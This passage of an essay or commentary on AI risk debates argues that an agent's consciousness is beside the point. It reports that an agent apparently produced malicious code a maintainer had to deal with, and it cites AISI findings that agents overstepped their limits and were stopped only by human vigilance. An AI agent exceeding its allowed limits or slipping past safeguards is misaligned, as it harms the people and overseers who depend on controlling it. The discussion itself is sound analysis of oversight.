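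People talk past each other about AI's dangers when one side warns about what an agent might do and the other answers that it isn't conscious. The maintainer faced the same malicious code whether or not the agent was conscious. Dushkin made a different mistake in September, when he commented on the employees' state of mind instead of addressing whether their fears were justified.

The dispute is over how often capable agents will overstep their limits in ordinary use, and whether people will catch them when they do. A sceptic can point out that in the British case safeguards were missing and no harm was done. But AISI says that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. It also says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is outside its tests.
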